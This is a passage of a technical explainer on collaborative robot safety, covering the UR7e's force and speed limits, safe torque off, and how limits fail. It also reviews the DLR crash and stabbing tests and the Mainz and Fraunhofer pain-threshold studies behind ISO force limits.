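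Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) covers an arm that weighs 20.7 kilograms and can move its tool at about 4 metres per second. The arm's limits are accurate to within 25 newtons for force, 10 watts for power, 3 kilogram metres per second for momentum and 50 millimetres per second for tool speed. The difference between a force limit of 140 newtons and one of 150 is therefore smaller than the error. If the arm violates a limit, it enters a recovery mode with fixed limits, including 100 newtons of force and 250 millimetres per second. Position limits do not apply in that mode, so that someone can move the arm back into its permitted range.

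The company also names two situations in which the force limit does not hold. The first is close to the base, where, as in the earlier calculation, a joint has a short lever arm and can push very hard at low speed. The second is when the arm is nearly straight, which produces what Universal Robots calls the knee-joint effect, the same effect people use when they jam a door by straightening their legs against it.

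A simplified arm with two equal links shows how strong it is. If each link has length L and the elbow is bent by an angle θ from straight, an elbow torque τ pushes the hand outwards with a force of

F = τ ÷ (L × sin(θ/2))

With links of 0.4 metres and 30 newton metres at the elbow, the force is 150 newtons at a bend of 60 degrees and about 860 newtons at 10 degrees. Holding it to 150 newtons in the straighter pose would require an elbow limit of about 5 newton metres. Friction and model errors are about that large, which is probably why Universal Robots warns about the effect instead of promising to prevent it. The company marks two pinching zones for the UR7e. The first applies when the arm moves towards or away from the base with the first wrist joint at least 750 millimetres from it. The second applies when the arm moves around the base within 200 millimetres of it. The company advises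 users to keep obstacles out of these zones or to use position limits to keep the arm out.

The wrist torque limit is on by default. In recent versions of the software, a user who needs more pushing force can disable it after entering the safety password, but must then find another way to prevent clamping between the wrist, the load and the lower arm. When enabled, the same setting also limits the torque of the three larger joints, but Universal Robots states that this second limit is not safety-rated.

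All three makers use or recommend a password for safety settings. Universal Robots also keeps the arm unpowered while someone edits the settings, and requires that person to review and confirm the new configuration before the arm can run again. The screen then shows a safety checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings alone, which changes whenever they do. The company wants operators to be told to check this code before they work near the robot. The checksum doesn't prevent changes, so it protects only people who know the right code and look at it.

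### What a performance level promises

Universal Robots builds each of these functions to performance level d with a category 3 architecture. Level d requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in a million per hour, compared with three to ten in a million for level b. In a category 3 architecture, a single fault must not disable the function, and the system should detect the fault where reasonably practicable.

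Designers usually achieve this with two channels, whereas an ordinary clamp has one. Two sets of electronics read the same quantity and compare results, and either can stop the robot. Doosan uses two channels at the terminals for external safety devices, so each signal arrives twice. If the two copies differ, the robot treats the mismatch as a broken wire or failed part and cuts power to the motors.

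Universal Robots puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 0.18 in a million per hour for one function, a protective stop triggered by outside equipment. At that rate, a robot running around the clock would have one such failure in more than 600 years on average, and 10,000 robots could have up to 16 a year between them. A failure counts as dangerous if the function would not work when someone needed it. Most such failures would injure nobody, provided that somebody finds and repairs the fault.

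A performance level does not show that a force limit is set low enough to be safe. Two channels enforce a limit of 500 newtons as reliably as a limit of 50, even if the person nearby can only tolerate 50. The level also assumes that the robot is used for its intended purpose. Universal Robots restricts its arms to industrial use and excludes healthcare, any use near patients, and the lifting or handling of people. A learned policy that uses the same arm to help someone out of a chair is therefore outside the maker's assurances.

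Certification also affects which limits installers can count when they test a robot. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) tells them how to measure the force and pressure of a robot's contacts. For the measurement, they must switch off any force or speed limit that is not a safety function, or assume the worst case. Under that rule, they could not count a learned policy trained to be gentle, a PR2-style clamp or Franka's adjustable thresholds.

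The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d and category 3 for all safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The 2025 edition instead assigns a default level to each safety function, and designers must carry out a more extensive risk assessment to depart from it. An emergency stop needs only level c by default, while a protective stop needs d. The European Union adopted the new editions as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so machines that comply with them are legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standards cover.

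ISO 10218-1:2025 also divides industrial robots into two classes. Class 1 is for very weak robots that, on a reasonable assessment, pose no significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only level b. Class 2 contains all the others, which are the majority. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the standard includes test methods for the classes. The idea behind class 1 suits learned controllers well, although such weak robots cannot lift much. If a robot's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, no command can make them stronger, so the electronics that enforce the limits matter less.

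### Taking torque away, and limiting it safely

When a certified arm detects a violation, it needs a dependable way to stop pushing. The basic method is safe torque off, defined in IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for drives. A typical robot motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch its current in a precise pattern. Safe torque off blocks the pulses that trigger the transistors, so the motor produces no torque even if the policy keeps sending commands. SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept* describes a design in which an external safety controller switches off a 24-volt signal, and two internal channels with diagnostics then prevent the pulses.

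Removing torque is not the same as braking. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes safe torque off as a way to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, which simply coasts. A raised robot arm would coast downwards, so arms need mechanical brakes too. There are gentler stops, which Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches to the stop categories that machine builders use:

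- Category 0 is safe torque off, with power removed at once.
- In category 1, or safe stop 1, the drive brakes the motor under control and then removes torque.
- In category 2, or safe stop 2, the drive brakes the motor and holds it still with the power on.

Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the arm violates a limit or detects a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for a protective stop triggered by outside equipment. Category 0 suits violations and faults because a controlled stop relies on the drive to brake the arm, and the drive may no longer work properly.

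IEC 61800-5-2 also defines safely limited torque, which prevents a motor from exceeding a set torque and seems well suited to robots near people. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) argues that the drive is a good place to restrict torque as well as speed and position. Yet drives with this function seem hard to buy. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety sub-functions according to EN 61800-5-2* lists fifteen functions, including safely limited speed, acceleration and position, but not torque. Pilz's overview omits it too. This is probably because torque is harder to measure. An encoder measures position directly, and speed is easily calculated from that, but a drive has to infer torque from current and cannot measure how the gearbox changes it. Makers of complete arms know their own gears and lever arms, so they are better placed to certify a force limit than the maker of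 a general-purpose drive.

### Clamp or monitor

A torque limit can be a clamp, which holds the torque at its maximum and lets the robot continue, or a monitor, which does not alter the torque but stops the robot if it passes a threshold. The two affect a person quite differently. In drive standards, "safely limited speed" is normally a monitor. Pilz explains that the drive enforces the limit by stopping the motor when the speed exceeds it.

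If a hand is caught 10 centimetres from a joint's axis, a clamp at 20 newton metres lets the force rise to about 200 newtons and holds it there for as long as the policy keeps pushing. A monitor with the same threshold stops the arm, but only after the force has passed 200 newtons and continued to rise while the electronics react. The overshoot depends on the arm's speed and stiffness and on the reaction time, which matters most in an impact.

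What the arm does after stopping can matter more to the person than the overshoot. If the brakes lock while a hand is trapped, the squeeze may remain. Universal Robots warns that moving a joint against its brake takes a hard push or pull, and that larger arms may need more than one person. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Doosan offers a reaction that is better for some cases. After a collision, or when the force at the tool exceeds its limit, the arm can give way in the direction opposite to the collision and then wait.

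Monitors also give false alarms, and people respond by raising the thresholds. In SEW-EURODRIVE's *Determining the collision threshold values*, the engineer runs the robot without collisions, takes the largest deviation, adds a tolerance, and keeps increasing the threshold until false detections stop. The engineer then provokes a collision with a workpiece to check that the detector still responds. A threshold chosen this way is based on the model's errors rather than on what a hand can tolerate. Learned policies may cause more false alarms because their movements vary more than those of a fixed program, and any unusual movement can trigger one.

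Mecademic, a Canadian maker of small robot arms, has a command called *SetTorqueLimits* that shows how confusing the names can be. By default, it compares each motor's actual torque with the calculated torque and raises an event if the difference is too large. The programmer decides what happens then. Mecademic says the command is only meant to improve the chances of protecting the robot, its tool and the equipment around it.

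For an arm under a learned policy, it makes sense to use a clamp and a monitor that supervises it. The clamp limits every command immediately and causes no false alarms, so engineers have less reason to loosen it. The monitor ends a push that lasts too long or shows that the clamp has failed. Universal Robots already combines the two ideas. Its ordinary controller slows the arm to keep it within the limits, and a separate safety system stops the arm if it exceeds them.

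### How the limits fail

A wrong payload setting, which throws off the estimate of external torque, may be the easiest failure to cause. Suppose a robot picks up a two-kilogram bottle 0.8 metres from the shoulder and the payload setting isn't updated. The controller treats the extra torque, about 16 newton metres at the shoulder, as an external force pulling the hand down. If the hand then descends onto a person's arm, the first 20 newtons of the arm's upward push cancel the bottle's weight in the estimate, so every force threshold for downward contact is effectively 20 newtons higher. The opposite mistake is to drop the bottle and leave the setting at two kilograms, which makes the robot push upwards with 20 newtons.

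Universal Robots tells programmers to update the payload after the gripper closes and before the arm moves. This is easy when the robot packs identical boxes. But a vision-language-action model told to clear a table picks up objects that nobody has weighed, and it outputs motions but not the objects' masses. The arm can estimate a payload itself, but the maker's procedure involves moving it to four positions, which is impractical to repeat for every object. A designer can allow for the heaviest object the gripper can hold, but this means a lower force limit for everything else.

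Sensor drift is slower and harder to detect. Comparing two channels reveals a sensor that fails on its own, because the readings diverge. But if both sensors sit in the same warm joint and drift in the same direction, their readings can still match, and the comparison won't reveal the error. Regular checks against a force gauge are the best protection against this. DGUV calls for yearly inspections of collaborative robots and lists joint and brake wear among the things that can change contact forces.

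People and programs can also change the limits. Universal Robots lists unauthorised changes to the safety settings as a hazard and warns that failing to set a password can lead to injury or death. Its robots have a separate administrator password, which also gives access to the root account of the Linux computer inside, and the factory default is published in the manual. If an installer connects the robot to a network without changing that default, any software on the network could use it to log in as root, including an agent that a language model controls. Changing the safety settings still requires the other password, but it would be unwise to rely on that password alone.

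Firmware also needs protection, because new firmware could bypass the settings. Kollmorgen, an American maker of drives, requires a user name, a password and a checksum before one of its safety modules will accept an update, and the new firmware must arrive within 30 seconds (Kollmorgen, *SAFE.VERIFYFW*). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity requirements for the first time, so makers of industrial robots can no longer treat such protection as optional, though makers of research arms and home robots often work outside that standard.

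Programs can change some functions by design. Doosan Robotics' *change collision sensitivity* describes a call that immediately changes how sensitive every joint is to collisions. The call is for manual work such as teaching the arm in a tight space, and Doosan tells users to restore the default afterwards. A person can forget to do that, and a program can crash before it does. If a language model writes the robot's programs, the company deploying the robot should remove such calls from the library the model can use.

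The last failure can happen without any fault, when an arm takes longer to stop than somebody assumed. An arm that slows steadily from one metre per second over 300 milliseconds travels another 15 centimetres, and a heavy load or a worn brake can add to that. Universal Robots lets the user set a maximum stopping time and distance, and the arm then limits its speed so that it can always stop within them. Switching to stricter limits also takes up to 500 milliseconds after a sensor signals that someone is approaching, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in that time.

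DGUV also asks for contact forces to be rechecked after a program change. A conventional robot's program might change a few times a year. A company that retrains its policy every week would have to measure every week, or measure once with the arm pushing as hard and moving as fast as its certified limits allow, so that the result holds for any policy.

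## The German Aerospace Center's crash tests: what a joint can do during an impact

Torque clamps, contact monitors and safe stops all work through the joints, and a joint needs time to respond. From about 2007, Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer, Gerd Hirzinger and others at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) hit dummies, test rigs and a volunteer with robot arms, partly to find out whether a joint can respond in time. In a hard blow to the head it can't, because the force peaks and falls before the motors can reduce it. If the robot traps someone, though, the same response can prevent a broken bone.

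### The dummy and the head injury criterion

The first tests used DLR's own light arm, which weighs 14 kilograms and has a torque sensor in every joint. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) describes these tests, which took place at the test centre of ADAC, Germany's automobile club. The researchers studied unexpected frontal blows and left sharp edges for later. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) gives a fuller account. The arm struck a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. In the chosen pose, its effective mass (the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact) was about 4 kilograms.

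Car-safety engineers judge blows to the head mainly by the head injury criterion, or HIC, which they calculate from the head's acceleration:

HIC = largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. The engineer picks the interval, here at most 36 milliseconds long, that gives the highest value. An average of 24 g over 10 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 28. Doubling the acceleration would multiply the HIC by more than five, and doubling the duration would double it.

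According to the 2009 paper, two earlier groups of robotics researchers had calculated HIC with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Because the formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this error inflates the result about 300 times, so a blow with a true HIC of 5 comes out at 1,500. In the European car-safety rating, a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury and 1,000 to a 20% risk.

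The DLR arm's results were far below those values. Every measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the rating's safest band, and a simulated head impact at 2 metres per second had a HIC of 28.8. The ADAC staff were not surprised, because car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second.

The team then let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. They programmed it to keep going after contact, and the volunteer was not injured. The result is reassuring about blunt blows from a light arm, but the paper's phrase "the ultimate proof" of a very low risk is too strong for tests on one adult.

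### Heavy robots and broken faces

The next tests used three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests are expensive, so the team built a simple copy of the dummy's head. In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2009) later set out to verify the group's earlier findings with ADAC's standard equipment.

At the same speed, the HIC values for the two heaviest robots hardly differed, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. The team explains this with a model in which two masses collide through a spring. The peak force is proportional to speed, and it also depends on the stiffness of the contact. As the robot gets heavier, the force approaches a maximum, and the share of that maximum that a given robot reaches is

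share = √(m_R ÷ (m_R + m_H))

where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the mass of the head. With a head of about 4 kilograms, the DLR arm already reaches 71% of the maximum, and a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms reaches 90%. Beyond that, extra weight makes little difference. Haddadin and colleagues compare a blow from an infinitely heavy robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at that speed.

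A blow can have a very low HIC and still put someone in hospital, because the criterion is meant to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones, such as a broken nose. The contact forces in the tests were in the thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. In the team's simulations, a heavy robot could break most of these bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. The forehead generally withstood blows up to about 2 metres per second, but at that speed even a light arm could break the upper jaw.

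Those simulations are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the stiffest bones in the literature. The simulated forehead breaks at an impact energy of 10 joules. When researchers dropped cadaver heads, fractures were unusual below 50 joules, although another study found them at 37 joules. Haddadin and colleagues think their limits are cautious by roughly a factor of two.

Speed remains the main concern. At 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot produced a HIC of 246, which the team equates with a 3.6% chance of serious injury. Some current arms can move that fast, including the UR7e described earlier, whose tool can reach about 4 metres per second. The reassuring results at 2 metres per second apply to such an arm only if something reliably keeps it from exceeding that speed.

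### Ten milliseconds

Before an arm can react to a person, it has to detect the contact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, describe two ways of doing this with joint torque sensors:

- The first tracks the arm's momentum and attributes unexplained changes to external torque. The result is a smoothed copy of the real external torque, so it lags slightly.
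- The second calculates the torque that the planned movement should need and subtracts it from the measured torque. It is less noisy, but it assumes that the arm closely follows a smooth plan.

The paper recommends the first method for movements that are not smooth, such as those generated on the spot from camera images. The movements of a vision-language-action model fit that description well. With either method, the collision threshold was initially 10% of each joint's maximum nominal torque. Filtering out slow changes let the team halve the threshold, but slow pushes then go undetected unless a second detector covers them.

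In a head impact at 2 metres per second, the main force peak lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the joint torque had barely begun to rise by the time the peak ended. The gears and torque sensors flex a little, which delays the shock as it travels from the hand through the arm to the joint. During the peak, the head is in effect colliding with only the arm's outer structure, before the motors are involved.

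To check whether faster detection would help, the team triggered the reaction from an accelerometer on the part that struck the dummy, which is about as fast as detection can be. The controller changed mode within a millisecond, but the injury measures were the same as with no reaction.

As a rough example, an effective mass of 4 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second has a momentum of 8 kilogram metres per second, and stopping it in 10 milliseconds takes an average force of 800 newtons. A joint that can produce 100 newton metres and is 0.8 metres from the point of contact can pull back with 125 newtons. That removes only about 16% of the momentum in that time, even if the full reverse torque reaches the hand at the first instant of contact.

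In simulations, making the joints softer than the DLR arm's did not lower the HIC either; it stayed at exactly 28.8. Soft joints can even be more dangerous, because a spring can store energy and then release it, moving the arm faster than the motor alone could.

In tests at 1 metre per second and above, the torque in the DLR arm's joints exceeded the specified maximum for several milliseconds during the impact. A drive can limit the torque its motor produces, but not the torque that a collision applies to the joint from outside.

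Protection against a hard, free blow must therefore be in place before contact. Reducing speed is the most effective measure, a lower effective mass helps in light robots, and soft padding reduces the impact force. As a mechanical safeguard, the smallest KUKA robot had a flange that broke away when the force at the tool passed a threshold. Only the flange and the striking part, 1.4 kilograms together, then took part in the collision, and this robot's Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value was lower than the DLR arm's.

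Softer parts of the body give the robot more time to react. When the DLR arm hit a person's chest at 0.7 metres per second, it detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds. Its reaction kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero in under 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have passed 150 newtons. Results for an outstretched arm were between those for the chest and the head. At 1.5 metres per second, the reaction could not reduce the first short peak, but it ended the push that followed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the safety limits in current standards, still divides a typical collision in this way, into a transient phase and then a quasi-static one.

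### When the body part is trapped

If a wall stops the person from moving away, the robot's remaining energy has to go into the body or the brakes, and the robot's weight matters a great deal. The table shows results from the free-impact formula, calculated here for a 4-kilogram head, alongside the forces the DLR team simulated for trapped people at 2 metres per second.

| Robot | Weight | Effective mass | Share of maximum force, free head | Force on trapped upper jaw | Force on trapped chest |
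|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR arm | 14 kg | 4 kg | 71% | 1,200 N | 740 N |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 2,200 N | 850 N |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5,100 N | 2,800–2,900 N |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | over 99% | 23,600 N | 14,300–15,500 N |

The chest figures come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007). The largest robot compressed the simulated chest by at least 228 millimetres, roughly the whole depth of an adult's chest, which would be fatal.

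Every robot in these simulations braked as hard as it could after contact. This was far from enough for a heavy robot, which needs more distance to stop than a trapped body can compress. A heavy robot that could trap someone therefore needs a low speed limit as well as a fast reaction. The light arm, moving at 1 metre per second, exerted about 600 newtons on the trapped jaw, slightly below the 660 newtons at which the team assumes the bone breaks.

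The joint's reaction helps most when the arm traps a person slowly. In one test, the arm pushed the dummy's head at 0.2 metres per second and bent its neck. After a brief peak, the force on the neck fell if the robot detected the contact. Without detection, the force rose steadily, as it does whenever something blocks a position controller. The forces in this test were well below the 1,100 newtons that the team treats as critical for a neck.

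The danger is greatest when the arm is almost straight, because of the knee-joint effect described earlier. Haddadin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the DLR arm slowly straightened against a trapped face. At full torque, the arm could break the upper jaw if it made contact within roughly the last 27 centimetres before full extension. With contact detection set at 10% of maximum torque, this range shrank to about 2 centimetres. The HIC would not reflect this injury, because a slowly crushed head hardly accelerates.

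That calculation assumes a rigid arm that stops instantly. The team also ran a fuller simulation with flexible joints, a joint speed of 120 degrees per second and a detection threshold of 2%, the lowest they could then achieve. In this simulation, the force stayed below 660 newtons even when the arm hit the face 16 millimetres short of full stretch, and the arm then backed away.

A 2% threshold is hard to keep in everyday use. For a joint that can produce 100 newton metres, the threshold is 2 newton metres. The unweighed two-kilogram bottle in the earlier example adds about 16 newton metres at the shoulder, so the arm would register a collision whenever it picked up a similar object.

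The choice of reaction also affects what happens after the first peak in force. Haddadin and colleagues compared several reactions at 0.4 metres per second on a test rig that imitated a human arm. The first peak was over in less than 25 milliseconds and was the same for all of them. Afterwards, an arm that stopped or retreated moved only another 10 to 12 millimetres. An arm that "floated", holding up its own weight but yielding to any push, moved further, and its force took up to 400 milliseconds to die away. The team recommends retreating first and then floating, so that the person can push the arm aside. This is better for a trapped person than locking the brakes.

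### A robot holding a knife

Blunt tests are of little use for judging a robot that is cutting vegetables, so the DLR team fitted the arm with a scalpel, scissors, two kinds of knife and a screwdriver. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that the arm stabbed a silicone block and the leg of a dead pig, whose flesh is similar to human flesh. *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010) reports that the team ran tests with contact detection off and on, and that the targets included a volunteer's arm.

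The main study is *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011). In its first trial, the arm drove a kitchen knife into silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for robots working with people. The target was 8 centimetres below the surface. When the arm did not react to contact, the force reached 220 newtons and the knife went in 35 millimetres, which could kill a person depending on where it struck.

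Contact detection is more likely to help here than in a blow to the head, because soft tissue resists gradually. At 0.25 metres per second, a knife takes 140 milliseconds to travel 35 millimetres. If the arm detected the contact as quickly as it did in the chest tests, the blade would have moved about 3.5 millimetres by then, and would move further while stopping. In the team's first report on tissue, *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot on Biological Tissues*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) claim high performance for their detection and reaction methods, even with sharp tools. In a forearm, a wound a few millimetres deep is much less serious than one 35 millimetres deep, but near an eye even the shallower wound could be devastating.

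A force limit does not make a blade safe, as the earlier pressure calculation showed. Haddadin and colleagues cite stabbing studies in which a knife needed an average of 76.5 newtons to penetrate bare skin and 173.2 newtons to penetrate skin covered by three layers of clothing. Some current force limits exceed the bare-skin figure, including the 100 newtons Universal Robots uses in its recovery mode. ISO 10218's old limit of 150 newtons, which the DLR team considered too strict for blunt contact, was nearly twice that figure. The stabbing figures are averages for the knives studied, and a scalpel should need less force. A sharper tool also meets less resistance, so it will probably go deeper before the external torque passes the detection threshold.

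Cutting takes force, and even a better torque sensor cannot distinguish a carrot from a finger. A threshold low enough to protect the finger may also stop the robot whenever it tries to cut a carrot. A robot that uses knives needs some other protection, such as a guard around the blade or a certified system that keeps people out of reach while it cuts.

### Bruises, fingers and children

A crash-test dummy measures what matters in a car crash, but it does not show bruising. The shape of the object that hits the head affects the head injury criterion only through the head's acceleration, whereas bruising depends largely on the energy absorbed per square centimetre of tissue. Haddadin and colleagues give 2.52 joules per square centimetre as a level above which tissue is injured, though bleeding under the skin is possible below it. In the light arm's head impact at 2 metres per second, about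 4 joules go into squeezing the two surfaces together. If one square centimetre of scalp absorbed all of that energy, it would exceed the limit, but spread over four square centimetres the energy would be well below it. A rounded robot and one with a protruding bolt could therefore produce similar dummy scores even if the bolt bruised a person much more severely.

The lack of data on hands is a bigger gap, because people reach into a robot's workspace with their hands. Dummies' arms lack suitable sensors, so the DLR team built its own test rig, which imitated one arm in one position and had no fingers. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes initial experiments with stand-ins for the human hand. It argues that limits from tests on trapped hands are a safe worst case for free hands, but may slow robots down more than necessary. It also calls for structured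 studies of soft-tissue injury in free collisions, so this information was still missing some 15 years after the first crash tests.

None of the results should be applied to children. Haddadin and colleagues warn that the cadaver data behind their bone limits vary widely and cannot be applied to children or elderly people. A child's lighter head also accelerates more in the same blow, and a robot hand working at table height is about level with a small child's face. The tests also leave out secondary injuries, such as those from a fall after the robot knocks someone over. An elderly person could stumble after a mild push, fall and break a hip, and neither the force at the robot's hand nor the dummy's HIC would reflect that injury.

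## The Mainz pain study and its successors: how much force a body tolerates

Crash-test dummies can help researchers estimate whether a blow would break a bone, but not when a squeeze would start to hurt, so researchers in Mainz and Magdeburg pressed on volunteers, or struck them lightly, until they reported pain. ISO's current limits for contact between robots and people come partly from the Mainz tests and partly from older estimates. Some of these limits look too high compared with the newer Magdeburg measurements.

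### One hundred volunteers and a square probe

*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of pain sensitivity at the University of Mainz. The volunteers were 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men, according to *Pressure pain thresholds* (Umbreit, 2017). The researchers tested 29 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf.

The researchers used an algometer, a device that presses a probe against the body and measures the force. The probe was an aluminium block with a square face 14 millimetres wide and edges rounded to a 2-millimetre radius. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports that the researchers fixed the body part in position and that volunteers pressed a button when they reached their pain threshold, the point at which pressure becomes pain. The force rose slowly, so the results apply to clamping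 (quasi-static contact) and not directly to blows.

A hard block does not press evenly, so a thin film on the probe recorded how the pressure varied across its face. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report a test they ran with the same probe at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. On the back of the non-dominant hand, pain began at an average force of 44.5 newtons. Spread evenly over the face of the probe, that would be about 23 newtons per square centimetre, but the average peak pressure was 147, more than six times as much.

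ISO used the Mainz pressures in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. The limit for each place on the body is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the thresholds were at or below it. The limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple, 130 on the forehead, 190 on the back of the non-dominant hand and 300 on the pad of the dominant index finger.

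With this choice, a robot that presses exactly as hard as the limit allows will already cause some pain in about three quarters of people like the volunteers. Yet *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske, Umbreit et al., 2022) describes the specification's rule as forbidding any stress beyond the onset of pain. The pain should be slight for most of them, though people differ a great deal. At the temple and neck, the standard deviation in the Mainz data was about half the mean.

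### Pressure for small surfaces, force for large ones

ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, because a small hard part, such as the protruding bolt mentioned earlier, can hurt at a low force. With a large soft surface, the total force may be painful even though the pressure is low everywhere. Behrens and Pliske attribute this to the way the spinal cord adds up signals from nerve endings and passes them on once the sum exceeds a threshold, which can happen with a few strong signals or many weak ones.

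The two limits combine into one rule for a contact area A:

permitted force = pressure limit × A, up to a maximum equal to the force limit

For clamping on the thigh, for example, Behrens and Pliske propose a pressure limit of 80 newtons per square centimetre and a force limit of 160 newtons. The pressure limit is stricter for contact areas below 2 square centimetres, and the force limit is stricter for larger ones. A part with a face of 1 square centimetre could press with at most 80 newtons, and in practice with less, because the limit applies to the peak pressure.

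The Mainz probe was small and fairly hard-edged, or "semi-sharp" as researchers call it. Behrens and colleagues point out that the pressure limits measured with it therefore apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps somebody. Those limits do not show how hard a broad, padded surface may push.

ISO/TS 15066 had to rely on older material for its blunt-force limits. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the earlier limits as coming from literature studies and "random laboratory tests". *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports a search of more than 800 sources that found only a few studies of impacts on volunteers, and those did not clearly specify which level of harm they referred to. Studies on cadavers and animals could not fill the gap because they often used loads that would kill a person. The committee treated its limits as provisional for these reasons.

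The limits based on the Mainz study are still in force. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO carried them over unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2 in 2025, after Fraunhofer had published measurements that could have replaced them.

### Fraunhofer's algometer and pendulum

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer team tested 112 people of working age, in five groups, at 28 places on the body. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to nerves that control vital functions and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen. The team estimated that muscle's limits from other data.

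For clamping, the operator turned a crank that pushed the probe in at 1 millimetre per second. The volunteer held a switch and could press it further to make the probe spring back. For impacts, the team used a pendulum with a weight of roughly 6 or 16 kilograms. The operator released it from higher and higher positions, raising the speed by 0.05 metres per second each time, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The top speed was 1.25 metres per second. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so that they would not tense their muscles just before a blow.

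In both kinds of test, the team used two probes, the Mainz block and a 30-millimetre disc of soft foam that imitated a blunt surface. The tests produced about 29,000 individual results without causing even slight injuries.

This table gives some of the limits that Behrens and Pliske propose, with the Mainz pressures for comparison. D and ND stand for the dominant and non-dominant hand.

| Place on the body | Mainz: clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer: clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer: blunt clamping force (N) | Fraunhofer: blunt impact force (N) |
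|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Temple | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 240 | 100 | 150 |
| Index finger, end joint (D) | 280 | 140 | 160 | 450 |
| Back of the hand (ND) | 190 | 180 | 140 | 250 |
| Thigh | 250 | 80 | 160 | 220 |

Fraunhofer's clamping pressures are lower than the Mainz ones everywhere except the pelvic bone, and less than a third as high on the abdomen and thigh. They come from a control group of only 11 people, which would normally favor the Mainz figures, but the impact tests, with much larger groups, also suggest that the Mainz pressures are too high. People tolerate more pressure when it is brief, yet at 18 of the 28 places Fraunhofer's limit for a brief blow is below the Mainz limit for sustained clamping.

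The difference may come from how the teams measured pressure. The forces at which pain began were much closer in the two studies than the pressures were. The film did not cover the rounded corners of the block, so both teams filled the gaps with estimates, and Behrens and colleagues are not certain that this method gives correct values. They also found that a South Korean study of 90 men produced pressures much closer to Fraunhofer's. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz limits reflect people's actual pain thresholds, and they want future standards to use the new limits. Although they are comparing a rival's data with their own, the evidence mostly supports them.

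Some of the provisional force limits also look too high. ISO/TS 15066 permits a clamping force of 140 newtons on the chest and 110 on the abdomen. Behrens and Pliske propose 60 to 90 newtons for the chest, depending on the location, and 60 for the abdomen. For the hands and fingers, the specification's limit of 140 newtons is within their proposed range of 130 to 190.

### What a single limit hides

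The raw data vary far more than a table of limits shows. When clamped on the forehead with the foam probe, volunteers reported pain at forces from 2.8 to 294 newtons.

Behrens and colleagues describe this variation with a log-logistic distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail towards high values. In its usual form, the share of people who feel pain at a force y or below is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (m ÷ y)^α)

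where m is the median threshold and α describes how closely the thresholds cluster around it. For clamping on the back of the non-dominant hand, the median was 107 newtons and the third quartile 143, which corresponds to an α of about 3.7. By that curve, a designer who wanted only one person in ten to feel any pain would have to choose about 59 newtons, less than half the third quartile. At the temple, where thresholds vary more, the same calculation gives about 9 newtons, slightly less than the weight of a litre of water.

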